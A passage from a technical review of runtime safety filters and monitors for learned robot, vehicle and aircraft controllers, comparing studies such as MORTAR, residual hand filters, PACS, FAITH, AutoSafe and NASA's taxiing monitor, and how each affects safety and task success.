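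On the laptop used in the test, MORTAR added 1.3 ms to an average control step of 7.5 ms. The total is well within the 16.7 ms a 60 Hz controller has for each step, but the average does not rule out occasional longer delays.

### Actions that only look safe to the predictor

All five requirements describe completing the task. Point reaching, for example, only requires the robot's finger to come close enough to the target at some moment in the run, so a robot that hit a bystander's hand on the way would still pass. The results therefore show that MORTAR can make a controller somewhat more successful, but not that it prevents harm. A limit on contact force or on the distance to a person would fit into the same method, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

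The labels are also unreliable for individual actions because, as in SAFE's training data, the correct steps of a failed run get the same bad score as the mistake. In SAFE, this only caused wrong alarms, but MORTAR also uses the predictor to choose the new action, so the problem can affect the repair too.

The accuracy figures are therefore an incomplete test. A predictor could score well from the state alone, for example by recognizing that the ball is near the edge of the tray, without learning anything about which action would bring the ball back. Repair depends entirely on how the prediction changes with the action, which accuracy doesn't measure directly.

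The search uses the same technique that produces adversarial examples, which change a network's answer without changing what the input really is. It can therefore also find an action that raises the predicted robustness without making the robot any safer. The small number of steps, the limits on the action and the cap on the prediction reduce this risk. Wang and colleagues could have measured the remaining risk by comparing the predicted robustness after repair with the robustness that the runs then achieved, but they report only success rates.

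One experiment suggests that a longer search can find more of the predictor's mistakes. It replaced MORTAR's three-step search with up to 100 iterations of Nelder–Mead, a general search algorithm. Success at peg insertion with PPO fell to 68%, compared with 82% without repair and 86% with MORTAR's search. But the longer search did better than MORTAR's in four of the 16 comparisons, including strict cube stacking with TRPO (90% against 83%), so the effect depends on the task. The longer search was also too slow, at 28 ms per step.

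MORTAR does not guarantee that a repaired action is safe. Adding a conformal margin calibrated on ordinary runs would not guarantee it either. The search tends to select actions whose safety the predictor overestimates, so the predictor's errors are likely to be larger on repaired actions than on the calibration set.

### Training the correction itself

MORTAR's predictor learns from recorded runs that contain no repairs, so it gets no feedback when a repair goes wrong. A residual filter, which is a second policy that adds a correction to each action of a frozen task policy, gets this feedback because it learns by trial and error with its corrections in effect. If a correction looks safe but causes a failure in the simulator, the filter receives a lower reward. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* uses the same design to improve task performance.

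In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained residual filters for a robot hand with 16 motors. The hand moves an object between its fingers to a target position and orientation, then receives the next target. The safety requirement is not to drop the object.

Twenty times a second, the task policy proposes a number between −1 and 1 for each motor. The filter receives this proposal, the hand's joint readings and the position of the object (or a camera image), and outputs a correction for each motor. The hand executes the sum, cut off at −1 and 1. During training, the filter earns a reward at every step until the object falls:

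reward = 1 / (1 + *w* × *c*)

where *c* is the average squared correction over the 16 motors and *w* sets how much corrections cost. A step without a correction earns 1. If *w* is 0.5 and the filter shifts every motor by 0.5, *c* is 0.25 and the step earns 0.89.

A drop ends all further reward, which is worth up to 100 steps' reward after the usual discounting. A large correction reduces the reward by 0.11, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a drop by little more than 0.1 percentage points. Small corrections barely reduce the reward because the formula squares them, so training tends to produce slight changes to nearly every action.

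Chuang and colleagues adapted this method from ResSafe, which Qu and colleagues designed for humanoid robots. ResSafe subtracted a penalty for each correction, so the reward could become negative. A filter could then score better by failing early, so ResSafe added a large penalty for failure to prevent this. With the new formula, the reward is always positive, so each additional safe step increases the filter's score.

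The value of *w* varies from 0 to 2 during training, and the filter receives it as an input, so an operator can adjust the filter's caution later without retraining. In simulation with a rubber duck at *w* = 2, the hand reached 93% of its targets and dropped the duck on 7.2% of them. These rates were 91% and 4.5% at *w* = 0.5, and 70% and 2.5% at *w* = 0.

Training a filter took about 4 hours, compared with about 30 hours or more for a new task policy. *CBF-RL* (2025) notes that a policy behind a filter may never learn the constraint itself, so the filter has to stay in place during operation.

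### Comparison with filters that use a safety critic

Other learned filters rely on a safety critic, a network that estimates how safe the system will remain after a given action. The filter in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, for example, rejects actions with poor estimates and works with any task policy. Chuang and colleagues trained a critic together with a fallback policy, which picks the action the critic rates safest, and tested two ways of using them. A switching filter executes the task policy's action until the critic predicts a drop, then uses the fallback action. A blending filter tests 16 actions between the two and, among those the critic rates safe enough, picks the one closest to the task policy's action.

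The table shows results from 1,024 simulated hands, each given 50 targets for the rubber duck. A target counted as reached if the hand brought the duck within 2 cm and 0.4 radians (23°) of it. Each critic-based filter can be set to be more or less cautious, and the table shows one setting for each.

| Filter | Targets reached | Drops, share of targets | Average time to first drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
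| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
| Residual, *w* = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |
| Blending | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
| Switching | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |

The residual filter halved the drops with little loss of success, while the blending filter lowered success by 10 points for a similar reduction. Chuang and colleagues suggest that many drops are hard to foresee, because an object in a seemingly stable grasp can slip after a barely visible finger movement. A filter that relies on a critic intervenes only after the critic detects danger, whereas the residual filter adjusts actions continuously.

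The comparison favors the residual filter in some ways. During training, a network with access to the exact simulated state helped it, while the critic had to learn from the noisier data available on the real robot. The training algorithms also differed. Chuang and colleagues trained each type of filter three times and kept the run that reached the most targets. The residual filter's three runs averaged 80.4% of targets reached and 3.8% dropped, so the chosen run was much better at the task than a typical one. Even this average beats the blending setting with a similar drop rate, which reached 73.6% and dropped 3.9%.

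The form of the penalty also matters greatly. When Chuang and colleagues penalized the absolute size of the corrections instead of their square, drops fell to 1.3%, but the hand reached only 21.7% of its targets.

### Drops on the real hand

The hardware test covered four objects (a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass) and six hand orientations. The hand attempted 4,800 targets over 13.3 hours, with 10 s for each. One version of the controller received the object's position from motion-capture cameras around the hand, and the other used only a depth camera on the wrist. Each row of the table covers 1,200 targets. Runs lasted 500 s, and a run without a drop counts as 500 s in the last column.

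| Object tracking and filter | Targets reached | Drops | Average time to first drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion capture, no filter | 1,142 | 16 | 334 s |
| Motion capture, with filter | 1,098 | 4 | 465 s |
| Wrist camera, no filter | 862 | 88 | 228 s |
| Wrist camera, with filter | 800 | 46 | 354 s |

With motion capture, the filter prevented 75% of the drops. Because so few drops occurred, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 22% to 94%, at 95% confidence and assuming drops are independent. The hand dropped the object 12 fewer times but missed 44 more targets, or nearly four more misses for each drop avoided. That trade is worth making for a wineglass but not for a rubber duck, and the duck had the largest increase in misses, with 29 more for 5 fewer drops. Some loss is to be expected, since the filter isn't given the target or rewarded for reaching it.

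With the wrist camera, the filter cut drops of the other three objects from 37 to 6, but drops of the wineglass only from 51 to 40. Chuang and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to poor vision. The controller's estimate of the glass's orientation was off by more than 45° in 21% of real time steps, compared with 0.1% in simulation, and the filter uses the same camera, so it is subject to the same errors. Poor vision can't be the full explanation, because the estimates for the knife were just as bad and the filter still reduced drops of the knife from 22 to 4.

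The filter added 0.6 ms to a typical decision with motion capture and 1.7 ms with the camera, out of a 50 ms control step.

### Tasks outside the filter's training

The benefit was less clear in situations that differed from training. With motion capture and targets spread over a larger region, the hand reached 149 of 200 targets without the filter and 124 with it. It dropped the wineglass twice in each case. When the arm swung the hand around, the object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without it, a difference that chance could explain. In 3 of the 40 trials with the filter, the fingers almost stopped moving, which kept the lightbulb in the hand but prevented the hand from rotating it.

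Chuang and colleagues also combined the hand with scripted arm movements for longer tasks. They raised *w* to 1.5 so that the filter would intervene less. Without the filter, the robot screwed in a lightbulb in 4 of 5 trials, turned a wineglass over and back in 7 of 10, and set a duck upright on a table in 7 of 10. With the filter, it succeeded in 3, 6 and 3 trials, respectively. The filter's training did not include picking things up or setting them down, and Chuang and colleagues say it is hard to tell why the robot did worse with the filter.

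Each filter works with only one object and one task policy, just as each MORTAR predictor works with one task and one controller. An engineer who retrains the controller therefore also has to retrain and retest its safety component.

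## How safety interventions affect task performance

A safety filter can lower task performance, as it did for the robot hand, which dropped fewer objects but missed more targets. Other interventions help the task by preventing failures that would stop the robot from finishing it, such as dropping the cup it is supposed to put on the shelf. The effect depends on what would have happened without the intervention, how long the intervention takes, and whether the AI controller can continue from the resulting state.

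### Rescued runs and broken runs

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts both effects for a system that prevents task failures rather than safety violations. The system's monitor estimates how close the VLA policy π0.5 is to completing its task. When progress stalls, a planner tries out short action sequences in a learned model of the robot and its surroundings, executes the start of the best one, and returns control to the policy. The paper compares 3,000 pairs of simulated runs, with and without corrections, and varies the starting positions to make the policy fail more often.

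| Outcome without corrections | Succeeded with corrections | Failed with corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success (2,178 runs) | 2,076 | 102 |
| Failure (822 runs) | 369 | 453 |

With the monitor's corrections, the success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The monitor triggered corrections in 94% of the runs that would have failed and in 16% of those that would have succeeded. Among the corrected runs, just under half of those that would have failed succeeded, and about three in ten of those that would have succeeded failed.

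The corrections turned 45% of would-be failures into successes and 5% of would-be successes into failures, so at those rates they help only if the policy fails in more than about 9% of runs without them. π0.5 fails in only 2% of runs from the benchmark's normal starting positions. At the same rates, the corrections would lower its success rate there from 98% to about 94%, although needless corrections would probably be rarer in those familiar scenes.

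Even a harmless correction can delay a task. In the running example, a filter that keeps the car 40 m behind the slower one instead of 20 m makes it arrive only 1 s later, however long the trip. A robot arm that stops whenever a hand comes near can lose much more time, and if its task has a time limit, enough delay will make the task fail.

### Slowing down instead of moving aside

A policy trained by imitation learns what to do in the states its demonstrations covered. A safety filter that pushes a robot arm away from a person may leave it in a position that no demonstration passed through. The policy's next action is then unreliable and may need another correction. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that frequent or large corrections can make the motion drift far from the intended behavior.

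PACS, the path-consistent safety filter that Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) present in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoids this by changing only how fast the robot moves along its planned path. It works with diffusion policies and other policies that plan several actions at a time:

1. PACS turns the planned actions into a path and calculates the fastest motion along it that the robot's joints allow.
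2. It takes the next short stretch of this motion and adds a stop along the same path.
3. It calculates all the space that the robot could occupy during this motion, and all the space that a nearby person or object could reach. The calculation allows for sensor delay, measurement errors and the person's maximum speed and acceleration.
4. If the two regions do not overlap while the robot is moving, the robot executes the stretch. Otherwise, it executes the stop that passed the previous check.

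With PACS, the robot always has a verified stop available. For tasks that involve touching a person, PACS allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is low enough, for example 0.001 J for a fork near the face. Each check took 0.2 ms on average, and PACS can repeat it 1,000 times a second. The guarantee holds only within the assumed limits, so a moving arm could still hit a person who moves faster than the assumed maximum.

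In simulation, a robot arm lifted a cube, moved a can and fitted a square nut onto a peg while a ball moved around the tabletop. The table shows success rates over 100 runs per task.

| Control method | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, direct control of the hand | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| No filter, PACS's motion planning | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier-function filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
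| PACS, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

PACS did about as well as the unfiltered row that uses the same motion planning, so the braking itself had almost no effect on performance. But it scored about 20 percentage points lower than direct control, the other unfiltered row. Römer and colleagues attribute most of this gap to small errors in converting hand positions into joint positions. Their real-robot policies avoid the conversion because they output joint movements.

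Planning a motion through several actions also mattered. A version of PACS that handled one action at a time averaged only 41% to 44%.

The real-arm tests covered three tasks close to a person, with 30 runs for each row of the table below. In sorting, the robot put red blocks into a box while a person took the green ones. In handover, it took a block from a person's hand. In feeding, it put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action (VLA) policy.

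| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time in an unsafe state, no filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Average task success was 79% without the PACS filter and 80% with it, a difference of one run in 120. With so few runs, the filter could still be lowering the true success rate by up to about 9 points. Every run without the filter violated the safety requirement at some point, and no run with it did. A violation means the robot could have hit the person too hard, even if it touched nobody.

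Sorting took 32.6 s on average in successful runs. In a simplified version, with nobody at the table and the blocks always in the same places, it took 21.7 s. The robot probably spent some of the extra time waiting for the person.

### What the comparison says about barrier filters

The arm succeeded in 43% of sorting runs with a barrier-function filter and 80% with PACS. The filter often pushed the arm into positions outside the training data, and the policy usually took a few seconds to recover, if it recovered. This is good evidence that moving a diffusion policy off its path can make it fail the task. It is weaker evidence against barrier filters in general, because the study tested only one design, on tasks where the person or ball soon moves out of the way.

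Another test shows how much the design matters. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier filter on a simulated humanoid robot that had to follow walking commands without entering protected areas. Without the filter, the robot stayed out of these areas in 80.4% of runs. The table shows the effect of the filter's rate, which limits how fast the robot may approach a protected area. Return is the total reward for the walking task.

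| Barrier filter's rate | Safe runs | Share of unfiltered return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.95% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 90% |
| 1 | 99.71% | 97% |
| 5 | 94.80% | 98% |

A rate of 1 prevented nearly all violations and reduced the return by only 3%. One likely reason is that this filter changed the walking command rather than the policy's joint movements. The policy had trained on many different commands, so a corrected command was still similar to some of them.

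Another weakness of PACS, which did not show up in the tests, is that the robot stops and waits in front of any object that stays on its planned path. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, train the policy to handle a barrier filter pushing the robot off its path. They keep the number of demonstrations fixed but vary the routes, for example by curving them or shifting them left or right. If they know the hazards in advance, they can also record routes around real obstacles. In tests on a real arm with obstacles in its way, up to 90% of runs were both safe and successful, compared with 0% for policies trained on the usual demonstrations.

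They also prove that adding varied demonstrations brings the training data closer to the states that occur with the filter, assuming the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the old ones are. Engineers can check this assumption only after running the policy with the filter. The proof concerns only the coverage of states, not whether the policy succeeds in them.

### Training with the filter in place

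Reinforcement learning offers another way to prepare a policy, because the policy can practise with the filter switched on. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that such training need not sacrifice any performance that was safely available. Their theorem requires a perfect filter. The safe set here is the same as for a reachability filter: all the states from which some policy can keep the system safe. In every state of this set, a perfect filter meets two conditions:

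- Its output always keeps the system in the safe set, whatever the policy proposes.
- It leaves a proposal unchanged if the proposal already keeps the system in the safe set.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Let φ(*s*, *a*) be the filter's output when the policy proposes action *a* in state *s*, *r* the reward, *V* the value of a state and γ the discount on future rewards. Then

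max over all *a* of [*r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ × expected *V*(next state)] = max over safe *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × expected *V*(next state)]

The left side of the equation describes a policy that may propose any action but acts through the filter, while the right side describes a policy that may choose only safe actions. The two sides are equal because the filter can output every safe action and no others. This equation determines the value of every state, so the best policy with the filter achieves the same return as the best safe policy. A policy whose return is close to the best filtered return is therefore equally close to the best safe return.

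The best safe policy can still receive less reward than an unsafe one. In the running example, no safety filter lets the car hold 25 m/s behind the slower car.

The theorem also assumes that every run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the plant, the reward and the filter do not change over time. The system must use the same filter in training and in operation, and the learning algorithm must find a nearly optimal policy.

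Learned filters break several of these assumptions. The system can leave the safe set if a filter passes an unsafe action, and the best policy may become unreachable if it blocks a safe one. A Simplex monitor can also block safe actions, because its recovery region is usually smaller than the safe set. A filter that keeps learning in operation changes over time. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, even rarely, there may be no state in which safety is certain.

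Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting anything. One relied on a neural network's estimate of safety. It allowed some violations during training, but fewer than two methods without a filter. The other simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. This filter prevented every violation in all five training runs of each task, but it relied on a simulator that modeled the car exactly, and no exact model would be available for a real car.

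Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one, which agrees with the theorem. However, the comparison methods also discouraged violations, for example by ending the run after one, so the filters could still reduce reward relative to a policy that ignores safety.

### Policies that adapt to their filter

Two experiments from 2026 show what happens when a policy trains without its safety filter. In the first, from *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026), four-legged robots played a game in which an attacker tries to cross a line that a defender guards. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The paper's method, S2C, trains a safety filter, then trains the players with the filter on and keeps it on during games.

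They also trained players in four ways without the filter and then tested each with and without it. The table gives the simulation results. A game is safe if the player broke no safety rule.

| Training without the filter | Games won, no filter | Games won, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run ends after a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
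| Penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Limit on expected violations (CPO) | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Penalty that adapts during training | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

S2C won 77.5% of its games and played safely in 87.9%. For three of the other four methods, adding the filter lowered the win rate by 10 to 22 percentage points. Since a violation loses the game, the filter's interference must have lost these players more games than it saved by preventing violations. Wu and colleagues explain that players trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, which the filter keeps overriding.

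How much the filter hurts performance depends on the task. In a symmetric version, where both robots attack and defend, adding the filter changed wins by at most 7.4 points and increased them for three of the four methods. With S2C's own filter, its players still broke a safety rule in about one in eight games of the attack-and-defence version.

The other experiment isolates the effect of training with the filter more directly. In FAITH, Zhang and colleagues use a learned filter to correct each action and train the task policy on the results of the corrected actions. In a simulated task where a car drives around a circle, this policy earned an average return of 19.2 with no violations. When they trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards, the return fell to 9.0, and 1.6% of runs had violations. These are averages over only three training runs, but the difference is large.

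On the walking humanoid, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return, with violations in only 0.05% of runs. It performed about as well as the barrier filter with a rate of 1 and was slightly safer.

When no action is safe, FAITH picks the action with the least predicted harm. In one test, a hard push sent the humanoid towards a protected area representing a person, and the robot learned to fall away from it. This kept the robot out of the area in 85.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% without a filter, while its return fell from 123 to 80. It is sensible for a robot to fall to avoid hitting someone, but the most cautious barrier filter kept the robot out in 84.5% of runs with a return of 116, and chance could explain the 1-point difference in safety. FAITH had a clearer advantage in runs where every method failed, because the robot went less far into the area with FAITH than with the other methods.

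### Gradual instead of abrupt intervention

The theorem says how good a policy trained with a filter can become, not how easily it gets there. When a backup controller takes over completely, every unsafe proposal leads to the same action and the same result. The learning algorithm then gets little information about which proposals to prefer. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, address this with AutoSafe, which blends the two controllers' actions:

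action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × backup's action

The weight λ depends on a safety margin *m*, which is 1 well inside the backup's recovery region and 0 at its edge:

λ = (e^(*p*(1 − *m*)) − 1) / (e^*p* − 1)

At the edge, λ is 1 and the backup has full control, as in Simplex. The parameter *p* sets how late the backup's influence builds up, and AutoSafe learns it along with the policy. Suppose the cruise controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the backup would brake at 2.5 m/s², and the margin is 0.5. The car then accelerates at 0.3 m/s² if *p* = 1 (λ = 38%) and at about 1.7 m/s² if *p* = 5 (λ = 8%).

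In one experiment, a cart had to balance a pole at a target position, while the backup controller always steered towards the center of the track. With the target at the center, abrupt switching to the backup worked, and interventions became rarer as the policy learned. With the target 10 or 20 cm away, interventions under abrupt switching stopped becoming rarer after about 20,000 steps, whereas with blending, the backup's share of control kept falling.

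Cao and colleagues also compared AutoSafe with Simplex switching on four simulated systems, using the same kind of backup. AutoSafe had no violations on any of them. On a quadrotor drone, its average return was 741, compared with 18 for Simplex, which also had violations. On the cart and pole, AutoSafe averaged 478 and Simplex 385. For a four-legged robot, the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs, and Simplex did slightly better at controlling blood sugar. AutoSafe's blending therefore helps most where abrupt switching disrupts learning, and helps less once a policy has finished training.

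Blending can itself also cause a collision. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the average of their commands steers straight into it. AutoSafe gives the backup full control at the edge of the recovery region, but this prevents the collision only if the region accounts for the obstacle.

### How to report the effect of an intervention

A system can score well on either safety or task success and still be useless. In ten trials on a real robot, one of the unfiltered defenders in the touchdown game broke no safety rule but never stopped the human attacker. The unfiltered policies in the PACS study completed 79% of their runs, but none of them safely. That study therefore reports safe success, the share of runs that complete the task without any violation. Evaluations should also report safety and success separately, because safe success alone does not show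 whether a failed run was harmless. Success rates alone, like those for MORTAR, leave out any harm done during the task.

Average completion times can be misleading because studies often include only successful runs. In the sorting task, the robot failed far more often with the barrier filter than with PACS, but its average time was only slightly longer (35.8 s versus 32.6 s) because the barrier filter's average covers just 13 of 30 runs. Reporting the share of all runs that finish within set times, such as 30 s and 60 s, would avoid this problem.

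The intervention rate shows how much of the work the AI controller still does, but the right measure depends on the type of advice. For a switch, it is the share of time the backup is in control, and for PACS, it would be the time spent braking or waiting. The robot hand's filter slightly changes nearly every action, so a count of corrected actions would be misleading, and the average size of the corrections is more useful.

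Evaluations should report all four measures for the monitored system, the AI controller alone and the backup alone, under the same conditions. Comparison with the AI controller alone shows what the monitor changes, and comparison with the backup alone shows whether the AI controller is still worth having. For example, Mosaic's largest safety gain looks much less impressive beside the score of its conventional controller alone. If a filter's only fallback is to stop, running the backup alone would be pointless, so a simple conventional controller for the same task is a better comparison.

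Engineers can learn more from the same number of runs by pairing them, as Crosby and colleagues did. They match each run that uses the monitor with one that has the same starting conditions and disturbances but no monitor. They can then count the runs that succeeded only with the monitor separately from those that failed only with it. If the success rate is 80% both with and without the monitor, the monitor could have changed no outcomes, or it could have made ten runs in a hundred succeed and ten others fail.

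## Running monitors on real vehicles, aircraft and robots

A real car keeps moving while the monitor computes, so every delay between measurement and response reduces the warning time. A simulation can be paused until the monitor finishes. The monitor is also on the same vehicle as the AI controller and often uses the same computer and sensors, so one fault can disable both.

### Adding up the delays

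In the running example, the car breaks its gap requirement after 4 s. A backup that brakes at 2.5 m/s² has to start braking by 3 s, when the gap is 25 m. Suppose the system has these worst-case delays:

| Source of delay | Longest delay | Gap lost at 5 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for the next sensor reading | 0.1 s | 0.5 m |
| Wait for the monitor's next check | 0.1 s | 0.5 m |
| Judgement | 0.1 s | 0.5 m |
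| Switching to the backup | 0.05 s | 0.25 m |
| Brake response | 0.25 s | 1.25 m |
| Total | 0.6 s | 3 m |

The alarm threshold must therefore be at least 28 m, a gap the car reaches after 2.4 s. This gives a warning time of 1.6 s, of which the delays use 0.6 s. With a threshold of 25 m, the warning time would be 1 s and the gap would fall to 17 m.

The sum has to use the longest delays. Each of the two waits averages half its maximum, which lowers the total to 0.5 s, but a threshold based on that average would make the monitor react too late whenever the delays were longer.

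ASTM's industry standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), requires designers to account for all delays from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, including the time to choose a backup, start it and complete the maneuver. The backup's output must also be available as soon as the monitor selects it, so a backup that needs time to start up must already be running.

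Delay also limits how fast a vehicle can safely travel. In *Assurance and Security for AI CPS*, de Niz (2022) describes a vehicle whose lidar detects obstacles 20 m away and whose brakes can slow it by 10 m/s². Stopping from its speed limit of 20 m/s takes exactly 20 m, which leaves no room for delay. With a total delay of 0.6 s, the vehicle could safely drive at no more than about 15 m/s.

### Separating the monitor from the neural network

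Neural networks usually run on a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, with large software libraries not written for safety-critical use. This software can crash, and its response times vary widely. If the monitor and backup run on the same system, they can fail along with the network.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, split the system into two isolated domains on one computer. A hypervisor, a small layer of software that runs directly on the hardware, gives each domain its own processor cores and memory. The "rich" domain runs the neural network. The "safe" domain runs the monitor and the backup controller, and it has sole control of the motors. The network can only send proposed commands to the safe domain, which decides whether to use them. Two separate computers would also provide isolation, but they would take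 up more space, weigh more and use more power.

The first test system was a real rotary pendulum, a pole that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. The monitor computes an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pole and arm. The index is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of an ellipsoid of states from which the backup controller can recover. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network regains control when it falls below 0.1.

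This system has a control step of 4 ms. In 10,000 measurements, reading the sensors, computing the index and running the switching logic took at most 0.006 ms in total. Sending the state to the network and getting its command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. The slowest response met the deadline by about 0.02 ms, but 10,000 control steps cover only 40 s of operation, so longer delays may well occur. The monitor also checks whether a new command has arrived and can switch to the backup if it is late.

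Nesti and colleagues show a run in which a push made the network lose control, the backup steadied the pole and the network took over again. They do not report how often such recoveries succeeded. Their monitor checks only the current state, but the Simplex guarantee requires checking the predicted next state, so the evidence that the pendulum is safe comes partly from tests. They left out the prediction to save time and because their ellipsoid is a cautious estimate.

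The second system was a wheeled rover that drove through a 20 m corridor using a neural network. The monitor reads distances from a lidar and divides the space near the rover into three zones. In the outer two, it caps the speed at 1.5 m/s and 1 m/s. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue.

The lidar delivers a new scan every 0.1 s, in which time the rover travels 0.3 m at its top speed of 3 m/s. Communication between the domains usually adds 0.01 ms or less of delay. When Nesti and colleagues drove the rover towards a wall at close to top speed, the zones stopped it in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor issued a stop command within one scan.

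Nesti and colleagues also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a compromised rich domain. The monitor capped the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision. The side zones are small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 m wide. The researchers justify the zones' size partly by the network's normal limit of 1 m/s, which this test removed. One successful run is weak evidence that the zones are large enough at 2 m/s.

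Isolation on the rover required reserving two of the computer's four cores for the safe domain and dividing the network and USB ports between the domains. The study does not compare this design with one that runs everything in a single domain, so it shows that isolation is practical but not how many failures it prevents. Three of its authors hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

### When the monitor and the controller share a sensor

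Separate domains do not help if the network and the monitor receive the same wrong data. On the rover, both use distances from the same lidar. If the lidar misses an obstacle, the network may drive towards it and the monitor does not intervene. If the lidar reports an obstacle that is not there, the monitor stops the rover needlessly. Deliberate interference with a shared sensor can cause the same problems. Nesti and colleagues saw neither error in their tests, but they recommend a separate check for sensor faults.

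In ASTM's standard, a component called the input manager tests whether each value is in a possible range, such as 0° to 360° for a compass heading. It also tests whether independently measured values are consistent with each other over time.

Suppose the gap sensor in the running example freezes at 40 m. A range check would accept this value. But if separate sensors show that the car is closing at 5 m/s, the gap should shrink by 3 m in 0.6 s, so a consistency check with a 3 m tolerance would detect the fault after 0.6 s. The same check would miss a sensor that always reads 2 m too high, because its readings change at the right rate. Detecting that error requires a second measurement of the gap itself.

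Once the monitor detects a fault, it needs a response that works without the faulty sensor. The vehicle that de Niz describes also has a sonar, which detects obstacles only up to 5 m away and therefore limits the speed to 10 m/s. If the lidar fails at 20 m/s, the vehicle brakes at once and switches to the sonar when it has slowed to 10 m/s, which takes 15 m. An obstacle just beyond the lidar's 20 m range is then 5 m away, exactly the distance the vehicle still needs to stop. The calculation holds only if the monitor detects the failure immediately, since the vehicle travels 2 m during each 0.1 s of delay.

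### Learning limits before flight and checking them on board

A monitor on an aircraft needs limits that match what the aircraft's AI component can handle. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, a paper from NASA and Boeing by He, Schumann and Yu, combines two tools for this. SYSAI finds the limits by statistical analysis before flight, and R2U2 checks them on board.

The test system steers an aircraft as it taxis along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the center line and its heading error. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer. All experiments used the flight simulator X-Plane.

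SYSAI treats the whole system as a black box. It runs a simulation, adds the result to a statistical model of which conditions lead to success, and uses the model to choose the next simulation. It concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, where extra data are most useful. Choosing simulations carefully matters because each one takes about 3 minutes, according to He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*.

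The first experiments varied the aircraft's starting position and heading. Almost no run stayed within 30 ft of the center line, about half stayed within 40 ft, and all stayed within 50 ft. Runs that started left of the center line did much better than those that started right of it, which could indicate a problem with the training data, the camera position or the controller.

With a 40 ft limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The network had trained on bright images, and early morning images were much darker. In the afternoon, the aircraft's own shadow appeared on the runway. An onboard monitor can easily check the time, so it can use this window as an operating limit.

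Another experiment placed a black square on the image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. The square was harmless in many places but dangerous near the horizon and the front wheel. SYSAI turned these results into a risk map. On board, a conventional algorithm locates any blocked part of the image, and R2U2 compares its position with the map and checks that the blockage persists. This avoids switching off the network for every speck of dirt.

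R2U2 typically runs once or ten times a second and checks rules written in temporal logic, a family of formal languages that includes STL. For example, the aircraft must not roll backwards or exceed 5 m/s while taxiing. Another rule raises an alarm if the heading error stays above 10° for over 10 s. The wait prevents false alarms from brief errors, but it counts toward the delay budget. At 5 m/s with a 10° heading error, the aircraft drifts sideways at 0.87 m/s, so it would drift 8.7 m (28 ft) before the alarm, which is most of a 40 ft limit.

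The heading rule also uses the network's own estimate, so it can fail to detect that the network is steadily following the wrong line. He and colleagues say a more realistic system would add data such as GPS positions and runway maps, which would make this error detectable.

In their follow-up, He and Schumann let R2U2 choose between two networks, one that performs better overall and one that is less sensitive to dirt on the lens. R2U2 selects the second when dirt covers a critical part of the image, and switches to a conventional fallback if neither network is suitable. To prevent rapid switching, a rule can require poor image quality to last 10 s and the new network to have been inactive for 20 s.

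The experiments show that SYSAI can find conditions in which a network is unreliable and that engineers can turn those conditions into onboard rules. Neither paper measures how often the complete system stays on the runway with and without switching, so the experiments do not show how many failures the rules prevent. They also provide no evidence from a real aircraft.

### Ground collision avoidance in service

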